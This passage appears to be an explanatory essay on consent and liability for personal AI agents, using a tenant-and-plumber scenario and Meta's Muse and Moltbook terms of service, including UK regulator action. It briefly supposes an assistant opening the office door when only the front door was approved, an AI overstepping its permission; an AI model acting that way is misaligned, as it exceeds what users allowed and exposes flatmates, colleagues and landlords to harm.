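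Asking every guest before reading every calendar entry would be impractical, so by default the assistant should see only the busy times, which are enough to find an hour for the plumber. If a task requires more, the tenant could approve access to one entry without its notes or guest list. Even with her approval, the assistant shouldn't send a colleague's medical information to someone else.

The tenant may lack the authority to permit access to the office or the shared street door. The assistant shouldn't ask her to approve opening either door unless the owner's policy allows it, because asking her would wrongly imply that her approval was enough. Her lease may let her admit a plumber to the flat without her flatmate's agreement, but the flatmate should at least get a notification before a stranger walks in.

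### Who is responsible for an approved mistake?

Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions, according to The Straits Times. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought in 2026, has similar terms, including a clause that makes users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions (Financial Express, *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*). This is partly reasonable, because users choose the tasks and can withdraw access. If the tenant knowingly lets her assistant open the door to anyone who rings, Meta can't prevent every bad result.

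But the user doesn't control the model, the default settings or the wording of the prompts. If the tenant approves opening the front door and the assistant opens the office, her approval didn't cause the mistake. Responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the harm, and a company that designs a misleading prompt can correct it more easily than the person who reads it.

British regulators have already limited how far Meta can rely on its terms. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) says that consumer law applies to personal AI agents, so companies must give users clear information and fair terms. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that Meta had made its terms fairer after discussions with the regulator, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Media Drum World, citing WIRED, reports that the UK terms now require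 Meta to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. The terms still state that Muse's outputs may be inaccurate and that it may not complete actions as intended.

Media Drum World warns that a user who taps "yes" on a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't hers. A signed record of what the screen showed would make such disputes fairer, because it would show whether a tenant approved the wrong door or the assistant opened one she hadn't approved.

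The terms are also an agreement between Meta and its user. The flatmate, the landlord and the colleague on sick leave never accepted them, so the user's acceptance can't count as their consent. If a burglar got in through the tenant's door and stole her flatmate's laptop, a clause in the tenant's contract wouldn't by itself settle whether the flatmate could claim against the tenant, Meta or the lock company.
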